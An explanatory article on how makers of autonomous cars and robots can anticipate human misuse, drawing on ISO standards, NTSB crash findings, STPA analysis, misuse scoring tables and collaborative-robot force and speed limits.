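# Limiting harm when autonomous vehicles and robots are misused or misapplied

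## What misuse is, and what a control can do about it

Autonomous vehicles and robots sometimes injure people even though every part works as built, because of how, where or for what someone used them. Misuse is the use of a system in a way its maker did not intend, whether by mistake, by habit or on purpose. Misapplication is a kind of misuse in which someone uses the system for a task, in a place or with a group of people that its maker did not design it for. A control is any technical feature or procedure that makes misuse rarer or less harmful, such as a speed cap or a training course.

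On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was using BlueCruise, a hands-free mode in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the infotainment system had distracted the Ford's driver, who relied too much on the automation. Neither the driver nor the car braked. The Ford's collision avoidance system probably could not handle approaching a stationary car in the dark at nearly 75 mph. The board's list of safety issues covers drunk driving, federal oversight and the design of the system, but no broken part. In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford said the investigation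 had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise."

The robot case is a smaller one. In November 2025, staff at the science museum in Xiangyang, in the Chinese province of Hubei, were demonstrating a robot during a kindergarten group's visit. The staff misjudged the safe distance, and the robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the upper lip. The case was reported in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (胡, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai on who answers for safety at robot shows. Nothing in the article points to a fault in the robot.

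### Three things that misuse is not

*Safety of machinery* (2010) defines a malfunction as the "failure of a machine to perform an intended function." The document, also known as ISO 12100, is the International Organization for Standardization's general design standard for machines. If the Ford's steering motor had seized, the crash would have been caused by a malfunction. For road vehicles, a separate family of standards, ISO 26262, covers such faults in electrical and electronic systems.

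A design can also fall short in normal use. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues explain in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025) that a camera and software with no faults may still fail to detect an object in heavy fog because the contrast is too low. This is called a functional insufficiency, and it is the main subject of ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user and by other people on the road. It excludes cyberattacks, in which an outsider exploits a security weakness, and refers readers to ISO/SAE 21434 for those.

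An accident can involve both misuse and a design flaw. In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing behind a cordon in a shopping mall in Linyi, Shandong province. A boy crossed the cordon, and a robot struck him with its leg during a martial-arts routine. According to 胡, someone at the company that rented out the robots told reporters that a robot cannot stop a movement in time once it has received the command. Crossing the cordon was misuse by a bystander, but a robot that cannot stop mid-kick also has a design flaw. A maker who treated the accident only as misuse would overlook that flaw, which engineering can fix.

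The right control also depends on the kind of misuse. Early in 2026, a dancing humanoid robot knocked plates and chopsticks off a table at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. According to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, the company said that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than its usual setting, and that it "was not malfunctioning or out of control." *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot* (Ngo, 2026) reports an employee's account that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. Both accounts may be true. The company's describes misapplication, which calls for a limit on where the robot may dance, while the employee's describes a slip, which calls for a mode that nobody can start by accident.

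### Levels, operating limits and the safe way out

What counts as misuse of a car depends on what the car leaves to its driver. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society, and ISO adopts it. In outline it runs as follows:

| Level | What the system does | What is left to the person | Where the system works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | None of the driving | All of the driving | Does not apply |
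| 1, driver assistance | Shares steering and speed control with the driver | Watching the road, and stepping in when the system cannot cope | Set conditions only |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The same as at Level 1 | Set conditions only |
| 3, conditional automation | Also watches the road and reacts to it | Staying ready to take over | Set conditions only |
| 4, high automation | Also copes by itself when something goes wrong | No part of the driving | Set conditions only |
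| 5, full automation | The same as at Level 4 | No part of the driving | Everywhere |

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. A driver who reads a screen at Level 2 is misusing the car. At Level 3 the same driver may be within the rules if they can take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4 nobody has to watch the road, so any misuse comes from passengers, people outside the car or whoever dispatches it.

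The last column of the table refers to the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the maker designed the system to work. ISO 12100 has a less precise equivalent for machines in general. The designer starts by setting the machine's limits of use, space and time, which must account for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

When a vehicle cannot complete its trip safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state. Up to Level 3, a person may have to bring the vehicle to this state, but from Level 4 the system must do so by itself. A stopped vehicle can still be unsafe, as the Honda in San Antonio was.

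### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO divides misuse into direct and indirect. Direct misuse helps cause the system's dangerous behavior. In the standard's example, a driver switches on a highway function in town and the car fails to detect a stop sign. Indirect misuse doesn't change the system's behavior, but it makes a dangerous situation harder for anyone to control or makes the injury worse. Examples include a driver who falls asleep while a hands-free Level 2 system steers and a passenger who unbuckles the seat belt in a moving automated car.

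The classification does not depend on whether a control exists. Switching on a function outside its operational design domain is direct misuse even if the car would have refused, and the sleeping driver is an indirect misuser even if a camera raises the alarm. This rule is sensible for engineers because a misuse that a control already handles stays on the list, so they keep examining the control's weaknesses.

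Those weaknesses are half of the standard's account of how indirect misuse ends in harm. Take a Level 2 car with a camera that watches the driver. Harm requires three things at once:

1. Some condition of the scene exposes a weakness in the car's sensing, and the car takes a wrong path.
2. The driver is inattentive and does not correct it in time.
3. Some other condition exposes a weakness in the driver camera, which fails to catch the inattention in time.

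San Antonio fits the pattern fairly well. The car did not respond to a stationary vehicle, the driver kept looking away, and the NTSB found that each brief glance at the road restarted the monitoring system's distraction timer. Breaking any link in such a chain can prevent the harm, which is why it helps to have several controls. But the links may not be independent. Darkness can make a driver drowsy and also hide a stopped car, so an engineer who multiplies three small probabilities will underestimate the risk.

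ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but the distinction between direct and indirect misuse is also useful for robots. Starting the vigorous dance by accident is direct misuse because it changes what the robot does, while stepping over a cordon is indirect because it changes only who is in the way. The natural control for direct misuse is to keep the function from starting. Handling indirect misuse requires the system to detect a person and react.

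### Overreliance, and the trouble with the word "abuse"

Much of the research on automation uses a narrower vocabulary. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for human operators and automated systems in general. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with the automation.

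The San Antonio driver is a misuser in this sense, but the museum staff probably are not, because they misjudged a distance themselves rather than relying on automation to judge it. Overreliance is therefore only one cause of misuse. The four-way scheme is still useful for explaining causes. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse by the designer can promote both misuse and disuse by the operator. On that view, it is too hasty to blame the driver for looking away from a task that the design has made tedious.

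Disuse matters to anyone who designs a control, because a control is itself automation that people may come to ignore. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers forgetting how rare the event being detected is. Suppose a driver is dangerously inattentive in one of every thousand short intervals, and a monitor detects 99% of the dangerous intervals but also goes off in 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 intervals, it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms will be false.

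ISO 21448 uses "abuse" quite differently, to mean a user's deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. The standard excludes such "feature abuse" from its scope, along with altering the system and using it with intent to cause harm. GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles*, a catalog entry for the final draft, preserves the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues define abuse differently again, as the use of a vehicle by a driver who is incapable of driving it should the need arise. A sleeping driver would seem to fit that definition, but ISO 21448 gives sleeping at the wheel as an example of misuse.

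Other definitions depend on what people can be expected to do and do not mention motive. ISO 12100 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend "but which can result from readily predictable human behaviour." Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, uses nearly the same words, taken from a 1999 ISO/IEC guide. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to the term, covers use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior. Unlike ISO 12100, it also covers such use when it may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A warehouse robot that follows a bad order from another party's scheduling software could fall under the Act's wording, even though no human behavior was involved.

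The substitute hand does not count as foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448, but it should under ISO 12100 and the AI Act if people predictably do such things. Van der Ploeg and colleagues defend the exclusion because abuse is unpredictable and nobody can put accurate statistics on it. They have a point, since engineers applying ISO 21448 argue that the remaining risk meets a stated criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometers, and malicious acts do not occur at a steady rate per kilometer. But the drafting committee could foresee this act, since it offered it as an example. Intention does not clearly separate abuse from misuse either, because a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt also does so deliberately, and the standard counts that as misuse.

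The exclusion is best read as a limit on what one standard covers. If a maker treats it as permission to ignore the problem, drivers who deceive their own cars go unaddressed, because they are not outside attackers and the standard's overview of causes does not list them. Foreseeability is a better test. Misuse is reasonably foreseeable when a maker can expect it from what is known about people and the product, whatever the motive, and the maker must then design for it.

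### Safer design first, instructions last

Machine designers rank safety controls in a settled order of preference, usually called the three-step method. The first step is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces its risk by changing the machine itself. If design cannot reasonably eliminate a hazard or sufficiently reduce its risk, the designer adds guards or protective devices, such as a fence or a sensor that stops the machine when somebody comes near. The last step is to provide information for use, such as manuals, signs and warning lights. The organization that runs the machine can then add its own procedures, supervision and training, but ISO holds that measures built in at the design stage are preferable and usually more effective. ISO also has designers assume that a hazard left without protective measures will eventually hurt someone.

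The kicking robot illustrates this order. Zhou Di, a senior engineer whom 胡 interviewed after the museum accident, wanted limits on torque and range of motion to be mandatory for performing humanoids, and said many shows skip them for the sake of spectacle. Zhou also called for hard barriers for kicks and arm swings, an emergency stop button close at hand, and safety training for operators. In Zhou's view, safety must not depend on human anticipation, as it did in Xiangyang.

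The order matters for every hazard, but especially for misuse. ISO 12100 defines intended use as use in accordance with the instructions, so misuse begins when the instructions have already failed, because people either didn't read them or didn't follow them. Another warning would also depend on people reading and following it. Often the person at risk never receives the instructions at all. The girl in Xiangyang had no manual, and neither do most of the people a robot might hit.

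Information works better against honest mistakes. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example that some drivers believe automatic emergency braking detects every kind of obstacle, and a clear explanation might correct this belief. But they also review a 2018 road study by Banks and colleagues in which drivers often mistook which mode the car was in, even though they were alert and well motivated to stay in control. Drivers who know the rules can still make mistakes if the car does not clearly show its mode when they need to know it.

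Safer design also works without anyone knowing why the misuse occurred. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E using BlueCruise struck stopped cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 72 mph, where the limit was 45, and two people died. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to a mixture of intoxication, disengagement (probably from phone use and overreliance) and speeding. One warning probably could not have addressed all of these. The board found that at 45 mph the car's collision avoidance would have been more likely to warn sooner or make the crash less severe. A speed cap would have held the car to 45 whether the driver was drunk, distracted or in a hurry. A cap that the driver cannot remove also limits the harm from malice, which makes the dispute over deliberate abuse somewhat less contentious.

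A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), changes the wording of this order but apparently not its structure. It replaces "protective measures" with "risk reduction measures" and adds a reference to the evolving behavior of artificial intelligence to the material on identifying hazards. The contents list in *prEN ISO 12100*, from the Greek standards body ELOT, still includes the three-step method. The revision was still a draft in July 2026, when the German standards body opened a public enquiry that ran until September 14, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

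Design cannot remove all the danger, because the energy that makes a machine dangerous is often what makes it useful. ISO tells designers to weigh safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, and cost last. A dancing robot can do its job with gentler kicks, but a car that obeys every speed limit will still travel at 70 mph on a Texas highway. At that speed, safety depends heavily on whether the car can detect that its driver has stopped watching the road.

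## Finding the foreseeable misuses and deciding which need a control

A speed cap works whatever the driver is doing, but most other controls answer a particular misuse, so somebody has to think of the misuse first. Reading a screen at 75 mph was easy to predict. A restaurant guest asking a dancing robot to come closer was harder, though a team that had listed the people around the robot might have thought of it. The following procedure works for cars and robots alike:

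1. List everyone who will use the system or be near it, including passengers, cleaners, repair staff, children and later owners.
2. Write down what each of them must do, or avoid doing, for the system to be safe.
3. For each duty, ask how the person could omit it, do something unsafe in its place, do it too early or too late, or stop too soon or go on too long.
4. Add uses in the wrong place, for the wrong purpose, by the wrong person or with the wrong attachment.
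5. Score each misuse, rank them all, and decide which need a control.

Finding the foreseeable misuses goes better when people outside the design team take part. A night cleaner, for example, may know things about a warehouse aisle that the robot's designers do not. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), a paper about malicious use of openly shared robotics work, notes that the literature on risk assessment typically recommends a participatory process.

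The second step can reveal a design problem on its own. If a show robot's safety depends on five-year-olds staying two meters away, the team can stop there and change the design.

### Treating the driver as a controller

The third step comes from system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA models a system as a set of controllers that give commands to a process and receive feedback from it. A controller can be software or a person. It chooses what to do using an internal model of the process, called the process model, and a set of rules. According to VTT, a Finnish research organization, a person's process model is a mental model, and their rules are operating procedures or ways of making decisions.

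An accident can then happen with nothing broken, because a controller did something that was unsafe at that moment. Thomas (2018), in lecture slides on STPA, lists four types of unsafe control action. For the driver of a partially automated car, they might look like this:

- The driver does not brake, although the car has failed to react to a stopped vehicle.
- The driver brakes hard in the middle of an automated lane change.
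- The driver takes the wheel only after the car has left its lane.
- The driver takes over but lets go again before the system is back on.

A list like this doesn't explain why a driver would do any of these things. Green, Vernacchia and colleagues at General Motors and MIT include the reasons in *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016). They consider a driver who does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer has not reacted to an obstacle. They first list what the driver needs to know: whether parking assist is on, whether it is reacting properly and whether the obstacle is in the car's path. Then they look for ways the driver could be wrong about each. For example, parking assist may have switched itself off without the driver noticing, or the driver may have noticed the change but misunderstood it.

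Finally, they suppose that the driver has no false beliefs and still does not brake. The driver may not know that the brake works during automated parking, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the car to act. These explanations call for different controls. A clearer display would help a driver who missed the change of mode, but not one who sees the obstacle and is waiting for the car to act.

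Green and colleagues also counted the kinds of unsafe action by the computer and the driver in four parking systems, from Level 1 to Level 3. The computer's count rose from 5 to 28 as it took over more of the work, while the driver's stayed about the same, at 42, 41, 38 and 44. These counts don't measure how often each error occurs, but they are a good reason not to shorten the analysis of the driver just because a system is more automated.

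STPA yields no probabilities, and its results depend on the people doing it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper on using STPA with ISO 21448, cites a criticism by Zhu and colleagues that the lack of guidance on carrying it out leads to haphazard brainstorming. The paper still recommends STPA as a systematic way to check and extend a list that experts have already drawn up. The fourth step is needed because STPA starts from the designers' drawing of the system, which is unlikely to show a worker climbing on a robot to reach a shelf.

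### What ISO 21448 asks for

Clause 7.3.4 of the road-vehicle standard covers the analysis of reasonably foreseeable misuse, both direct and indirect. ISO treats direct misuse as a potential triggering condition, so the analyst lists switching on a highway function in town alongside heavy fog or an uncommon road sign. Indirect misuse cannot cause the car's error, so the analyst pairs it with errors that have other causes. For each wrong path the car might take, the analyst asks what happens if nobody is watching.

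*Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) summarizes a method for building misuse scenarios from an annex to the standard. The analyst begins with the function's purpose, users and environment, then lists possible misuses and turns them into scenarios that describe how the misuse happens and what could follow. The analyst then assesses each scenario's likelihood and severity, and how effective possible countermeasures would be. The analysis should cover honest errors as well as deliberate violations.

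In the fullest public example, *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the standard's 2019 forerunner to a generic Level 3 highway system. They did the work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. They sorted driver misuse by whether the driver perceives something wrongly, chooses badly or slips in carrying out the action, and found ten misuses. These include misunderstanding the warnings, trying to switch the system on outside its operational design domain, and being asleep when it is time to take over. A less obvious misuse is resting hands on the wheel and unintentionally switching the system off. Some Level 2 cars require hands on the wheel, so drivers used to those cars may do this out of habit.

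Becker and colleagues at first listed two misuses as hazards in their own right: a botched handover between car and driver, and accidentally switching off a safety function. They later reclassified both as possible causes of other hazards, such as leaving the lane. This is better because an analyst can't rate the severity of a misuse without knowing how it could hurt someone.

They also found no clear guidance on how detailed the entries should be. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts would need different scores or controls. "Driver not watching" should probably become two entries, because an alarm that gets a driver to look up from a phone may not wake one who is asleep.

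### Two worked tables

The tables below score misuses of two imaginary products from 1 to 3 on each of three scales. Severity runs from first aid (1) through hospital treatment (2) to death (3). Frequency runs from rare (1) to common (3) across all units sold, assuming the maker has added no controls. The averting score is 1 if somebody usually prevents the harm, 2 if somebody sometimes does and 3 if hardly anybody can. The scores are illustrative judgments, and a real team would base its own on evidence it had gathered.

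The first product is a Level 2 car for highways:

| Misuse | Severity | Frequency | Averting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver reads a phone while the car steers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Driver falls asleep | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Drunk driver relies on the car to get home | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Driver switches the system on in a street with cross traffic | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Driver fits a bicycle rack that blocks a rear sensor, and the car changes lanes into another vehicle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

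The misuse in the cross-traffic row is realistic. In a 2024 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office noted that many vehicles let drivers engage partial automation outside the conditions it was designed for. The row's averting score is 2 because pedestrians and other drivers can sometimes get out of the way at city speeds.

The second product is a wheeled robot with an arm that moves boxes around a warehouse:

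| Misuse | Severity | Frequency | Averting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker reaches under the arm for a dropped box without stopping the robot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| Technician restarts the robot while a colleague is still in the aisle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Manager sends the robot onto a shop floor open to customers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Worker fits a blade to the arm to open boxes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
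| Worker stands on the base to reach a high shelf | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The colleague in the aisle has done nothing wrong and may jump clear, so that row scores 2. The customers have done nothing wrong either, but some will be small children, and the score should be based on the person likely to be there who is least able to get out of the way.

Multiplying the scores is crude because they are ranks, not measurements. The blade comes fourth even though it could kill someone. A sensible team will therefore use the multiplied score to decide what to work on first, and will require either a control or a written reason for not having one for every misuse that could kill. Instead of multiplying scores, Becker and colleagues followed the 2019 document and kept any event that could injure someone and was not simply controllable.

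### No credit for the person misusing the system

The phone-reading driver gets an averting score of 3 because the drivers who brake in time are mostly the ones who were watching. A score of 1, given because drivers usually brake when something goes wrong, would lower the product from 27 to 9 and move this misuse from first to fourth place in the table.

Suppose, for example, that drivers look away 5% of the time, correct all of the car's errors when they are watching and correct none when they are not. Overall, they correct 95% of the errors. A team that multiplies the 5% chance that a driver is looking away by the 5% overall chance that a driver fails to react will conclude that one error in 400 goes uncorrected. The team gets this instead of the true figure, one in 20, because it has counted attentive drivers' reactions as protection against inattentive drivers.

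ISO's definition is consistent with this, since indirect misuse typically makes a danger harder to control. Becker and colleagues cautiously assumed throughout that the driver was not engaged and could not intervene in time, partly because crash data could not support a more generous rating. They were analyzing a Level 3 system, whose driver is allowed to look away, but a Level 2 driver who looks away without permission is no better able to intervene. More generally, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, argue that automation challenges the idea of human control as a primary basis for reducing hazards.

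A driver who switches on a highway system in town, believing that the car handles stop signs, has no reason to keep a foot near the brake, so the false belief behind the misuse also delays braking. The rule can still look harsh, because a driver who is watching closely could brake at a missed stop sign. But a maker that wants to count on drivers to do this should have test results to support it.

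### How often people misuse these systems

Frequency is usually the weakest of the three scores. The best-known recent evidence comes from NBC News, which identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from the office of Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, reports that 17 of them had appeared in 2026. The cars' driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), both require constant supervision.

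A rate needs a denominator, such as the hours that people drive with the system on. Dividing by the roughly 3.2 million FSD-equipped Teslas that NHTSA is investigating would give one video for every 74,000 cars, but that figure would mean very little because a sleeping driver is counted only if a passerby films the car and posts the video. In September 2026, Colorado police received a report of a Tesla on Interstate 70 whose driver and passenger both seemed to be asleep, but troopers could not find the car (Fedore, 2026, *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado*). Videos can also make the count too high. InsideEVs reported on a viral clip whose supposedly sleeping driver replied that her eyes were open. The 17 videos from 2026 may reflect more sleeping, more Teslas using the system or more people looking for something to film.

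Police cases have similar gaps, because such figures depend on where the police happen to be. NBC also found 13 cases of fines for dangerous use of the system, according to *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In November 2026, Ontario police charged a Model Y driver for sleeping at the wheel, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026).

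The videos show that people do this repeatedly, so a frequency score of 1 would be hard to defend, but they are not enough to choose between 2 and 3. They also show little about causes. Fedore also describes a Wyoming owner, Eric Secrist, who has dozed off by accident. An alarm may be enough for someone like him, but probably not for someone who has covered the cabin camera to nap.

Makers can get much better estimates for their own cars by reviewing a random sample of hours driven with the system on, but they need a large sample. If reviewers find no sleeping driver in 10,000 randomly chosen hours, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per 10,000 hours. A fleet that drives a million hours a day with the system on could still have up to about 300 sleeping drivers a day.

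Outsiders rarely see such data. Krishnamoorthi asked in his letter what Tesla has told NHTSA about how often drivers disengage and how well Tesla's safeguards work. According to Kevin Mullin's office, a group of lawmakers complained in 2024 that NHTSA had declined to add reporting requirements for autonomous vehicles and relied on third-party sources, including social media posts.

There is even less evidence for robots, and most of it is news reports of single accidents. Where data are missing, a team can estimate how likely a misuse is from how easy it is and what the person gains from it. For example, if a worker can fit the blade with two bolts and save an hour a day, the frequency score of 1 in the table is too low. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* similarly judges the likelihood of malicious misuse partly by the resources and methods someone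 would need.

### Where foreseeability ends

Makers have to design only for what is known about people and the product, including what has been in the news. Nobody requires them to foresee everything people will do, which would be impossible. Fortune (2018) reported that police in California had stopped a Tesla traveling at 70 mph by pulling in front of it and slowing it down. The driver appeared to be asleep, and the police suspected that Autopilot was on. A driver falling asleep is therefore now a foreseeable misuse of any Level 2 car.

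US regulators have treated at least this kind of misuse as the maker's responsibility. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, even though Tesla's documentation told them to supervise it. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to improve driver attention, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

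It remains unclear how much protection is enough. In the September 2026 letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, Krishnamoorthi wrote that regulators must ensure "adequate safeguards to prevent foreseeable misuse." He asked what findings would lead NHTSA to call a driver-monitoring system defective, and requested an answer by September 30. He also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD," which Tesla had reportedly begun to show drivers. The message seems to encourage misuse, since it prompts a drowsy driver to turn on a system that needs an alert driver to supervise it.

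Courts have also been willing to divide the blame between driver and maker. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, even though the driver had obviously misused Autopilot by reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla said it would appeal, and the verdict does not bind other courts. A California judge's ruling against Tesla in December 2025, cited in a letter from Senator Markey's office, concerned a separate issue, Tesla's deceptive marketing of Autopilot.

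The better version of the objection is about hindsight. After an accident, the misuse that caused it looks obvious, and nobody remembers the 200 others on the list. A dated record is the maker's best answer. For each misuse that it leaves without a control, the maker should record:

- what the misuse is and whom it could hurt
- where the team looked for evidence of frequency, and what it found
- the scores, and whom the averting score credits
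- the controls the team considered and why it rejected each one
- who accepted the remaining risk, and when
- what new evidence would reopen the decision

A manual's ban on a misuse is not a good enough reason to reject a control against it. A good reason might be that the control would create a greater danger, as when a robot's sudden stop would drop a heavy load on somebody.

Narrowly meeting a numerical risk criterion is also a weak reason to leave a misuse without a control. In *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied drivers who rely too much on automatic emergency braking at high speeds, where the system deliberately does not intervene. A first numerical analysis suggested that the scenario just met the criterion for acceptable risk. A fuller assessment, including simulator tests with human drivers,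 showed that significant risks could remain even though the braking system worked as designed. The record should therefore state how narrowly a misuse met the criterion and which assumptions about drivers the result depends on.

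## Limiting speed, force and energy so that any use does less harm

Physical limits, such as a speed cap on a car, are the strongest controls against misuse because they work regardless of what people are doing or why. A robot arm that can push with only 100 newtons (N), about the weight of ten kilograms, cannot crush a worker's chest, whether the worker reached under it for a dropped box or was shoved into it by a colleague as a joke.

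A small motor can't exceed its maximum force whatever the settings, so it is a more reliable limit than a software cap, which can malfunction or be changed. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, therefore lets testers count only limits that the maker has built as safety functions. Testers must switch off the others or assume the worst case.

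### How fast an arm may move if it could hit someone

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. ISO carried these limits unchanged into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

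An engineer still has to turn a force limit into a speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives this speed by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, representing the flesh. A robot of mass m_R moving at speed v hits a body part of mass m_H that is at rest.

1. The robot compresses the flesh and pushes the body part along. Compression peaks when both move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is m_R·v / (m_R + m_H).
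2. At that moment the two together have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it. The difference is ½μv², where μ = m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H).
3. The missing energy is in the compressed flesh. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k.
4. Equating the two energies gives v = F / √(μk).

If F is set to the limit for the body part, v is the highest speed at which the robot may hit that part. Whether the robot and the person then bounce apart doesn't matter, because the force has already peaked.

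For the chest, DGUV lists a limit of 140 N for squeezing and 280 N for a brief blow from which the person can recoil. The chest's stiffness is 25 N per millimeter, or 25,000 N per meter. The formula uses effective masses, meaning the share of each body's mass that takes part in the collision. With 40 kg for the person and 20 kg for the robot, μ is 13.3 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(13.3 × 25,000), or about 0.49 meters per second, less than a third of walking pace. At this speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimeters and absorbs 1.6 joules.

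The formula covers only the first impact, which the specification assumes lasts less than half a second. If the person cannot get away, the motors may keep pushing, so the arm also needs a limit of 140 N on the force it applies to the chest.

The robot's effective mass is the least certain of these numbers. ISO's shortcut adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts that carries a 5 kg box counts as 20 kg. The true figure depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues warn that the shortcut is often too cautious, but in some postures it underestimates the mass and permits an unsafe speed.

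### Where the force and pressure limits come from

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of the results. Taken literally, this means that about three quarters of the volunteers already felt some pain at the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications on injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the usual medical scale. The doubling for brief blows also comes from earlier literature.

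Most of the limits were provisional when ISO published them, according to *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), the final report on three further studies with volunteers. To test squeezing, the researchers used a hand crank to press a rod against the volunteer's body, and the volunteer held a switch that released it. To test blows, they used a pendulum and raised its speed in steps of about 0.01 m/s until the volunteer said "stop." The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not tense their muscles in advance. The doctors involved ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness.

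This work is a sensible basis for limits in a factory, but it doesn't supply a limit for a child. Pain begins well before serious injury, so an adult worker who is hit slightly harder than the limit allows will probably be sore rather than injured. But doctors screened the volunteers for health conditions that might put them at risk, and the pendulum was set up for people between 1.65 and 2.10 meters tall. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues also found that pain thresholds differ between men and women in some parts of the body.

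### What voids the limit

The calculated speed is safe only for the use the engineer had in mind. The table starts from the chest example and changes one thing at a time. In the second row, the load is 20 kg heavier.

| Situation | Force limit | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, blunt contact, person free to recoil | 280 N | 0.49 m/s |
| The same, with 25 kg in the gripper instead of 5 kg | 280 N | 0.40 m/s |
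| Person lying on the floor or standing against a wall | 140 N | 0.20 m/s |
| Corner of a tool, touching 0.25 cm² of skin | 60 N | 0.10 m/s |
| Edge of a blade, touching 0.01 cm² of skin | 2.4 N | 0.004 m/s |
| An adult's face instead of the chest | 65 N | 0.12 m/s |

The two rows for tools use the breastbone's pressure limit of 120 N per square centimeter, which is doubled for a brief blow. Pressure is force divided by area, so a smaller contact allows less force. Zanella and colleagues note that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. For this blow, that holds up to about 1.2 square centimeters, above which the force limit applies instead. A worker in the previous section's warehouse who bolts a blade to the arm doesn't change its mass, motors or speed, but lowers the safe speed to four millimeters per second.

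Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots, which makes force-limited arms, asked a 2016 safety conference whether it was acceptable for such a robot to handle a knife. The arithmetic suggests that it is not, unless a separate safeguard keeps people away from the knife.

A person on the floor is in more danger because the body cannot move away, so the flesh absorbs all of the robot's energy. The formula accounts for this by treating the person's mass as infinite, which raises μ to the robot's full 20 kg. ISO's method uses the lower force limit for trapped people but does not change μ, so it would permit a speed of 0.24 m/s instead of 0.20 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that the method may therefore underestimate the risk, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

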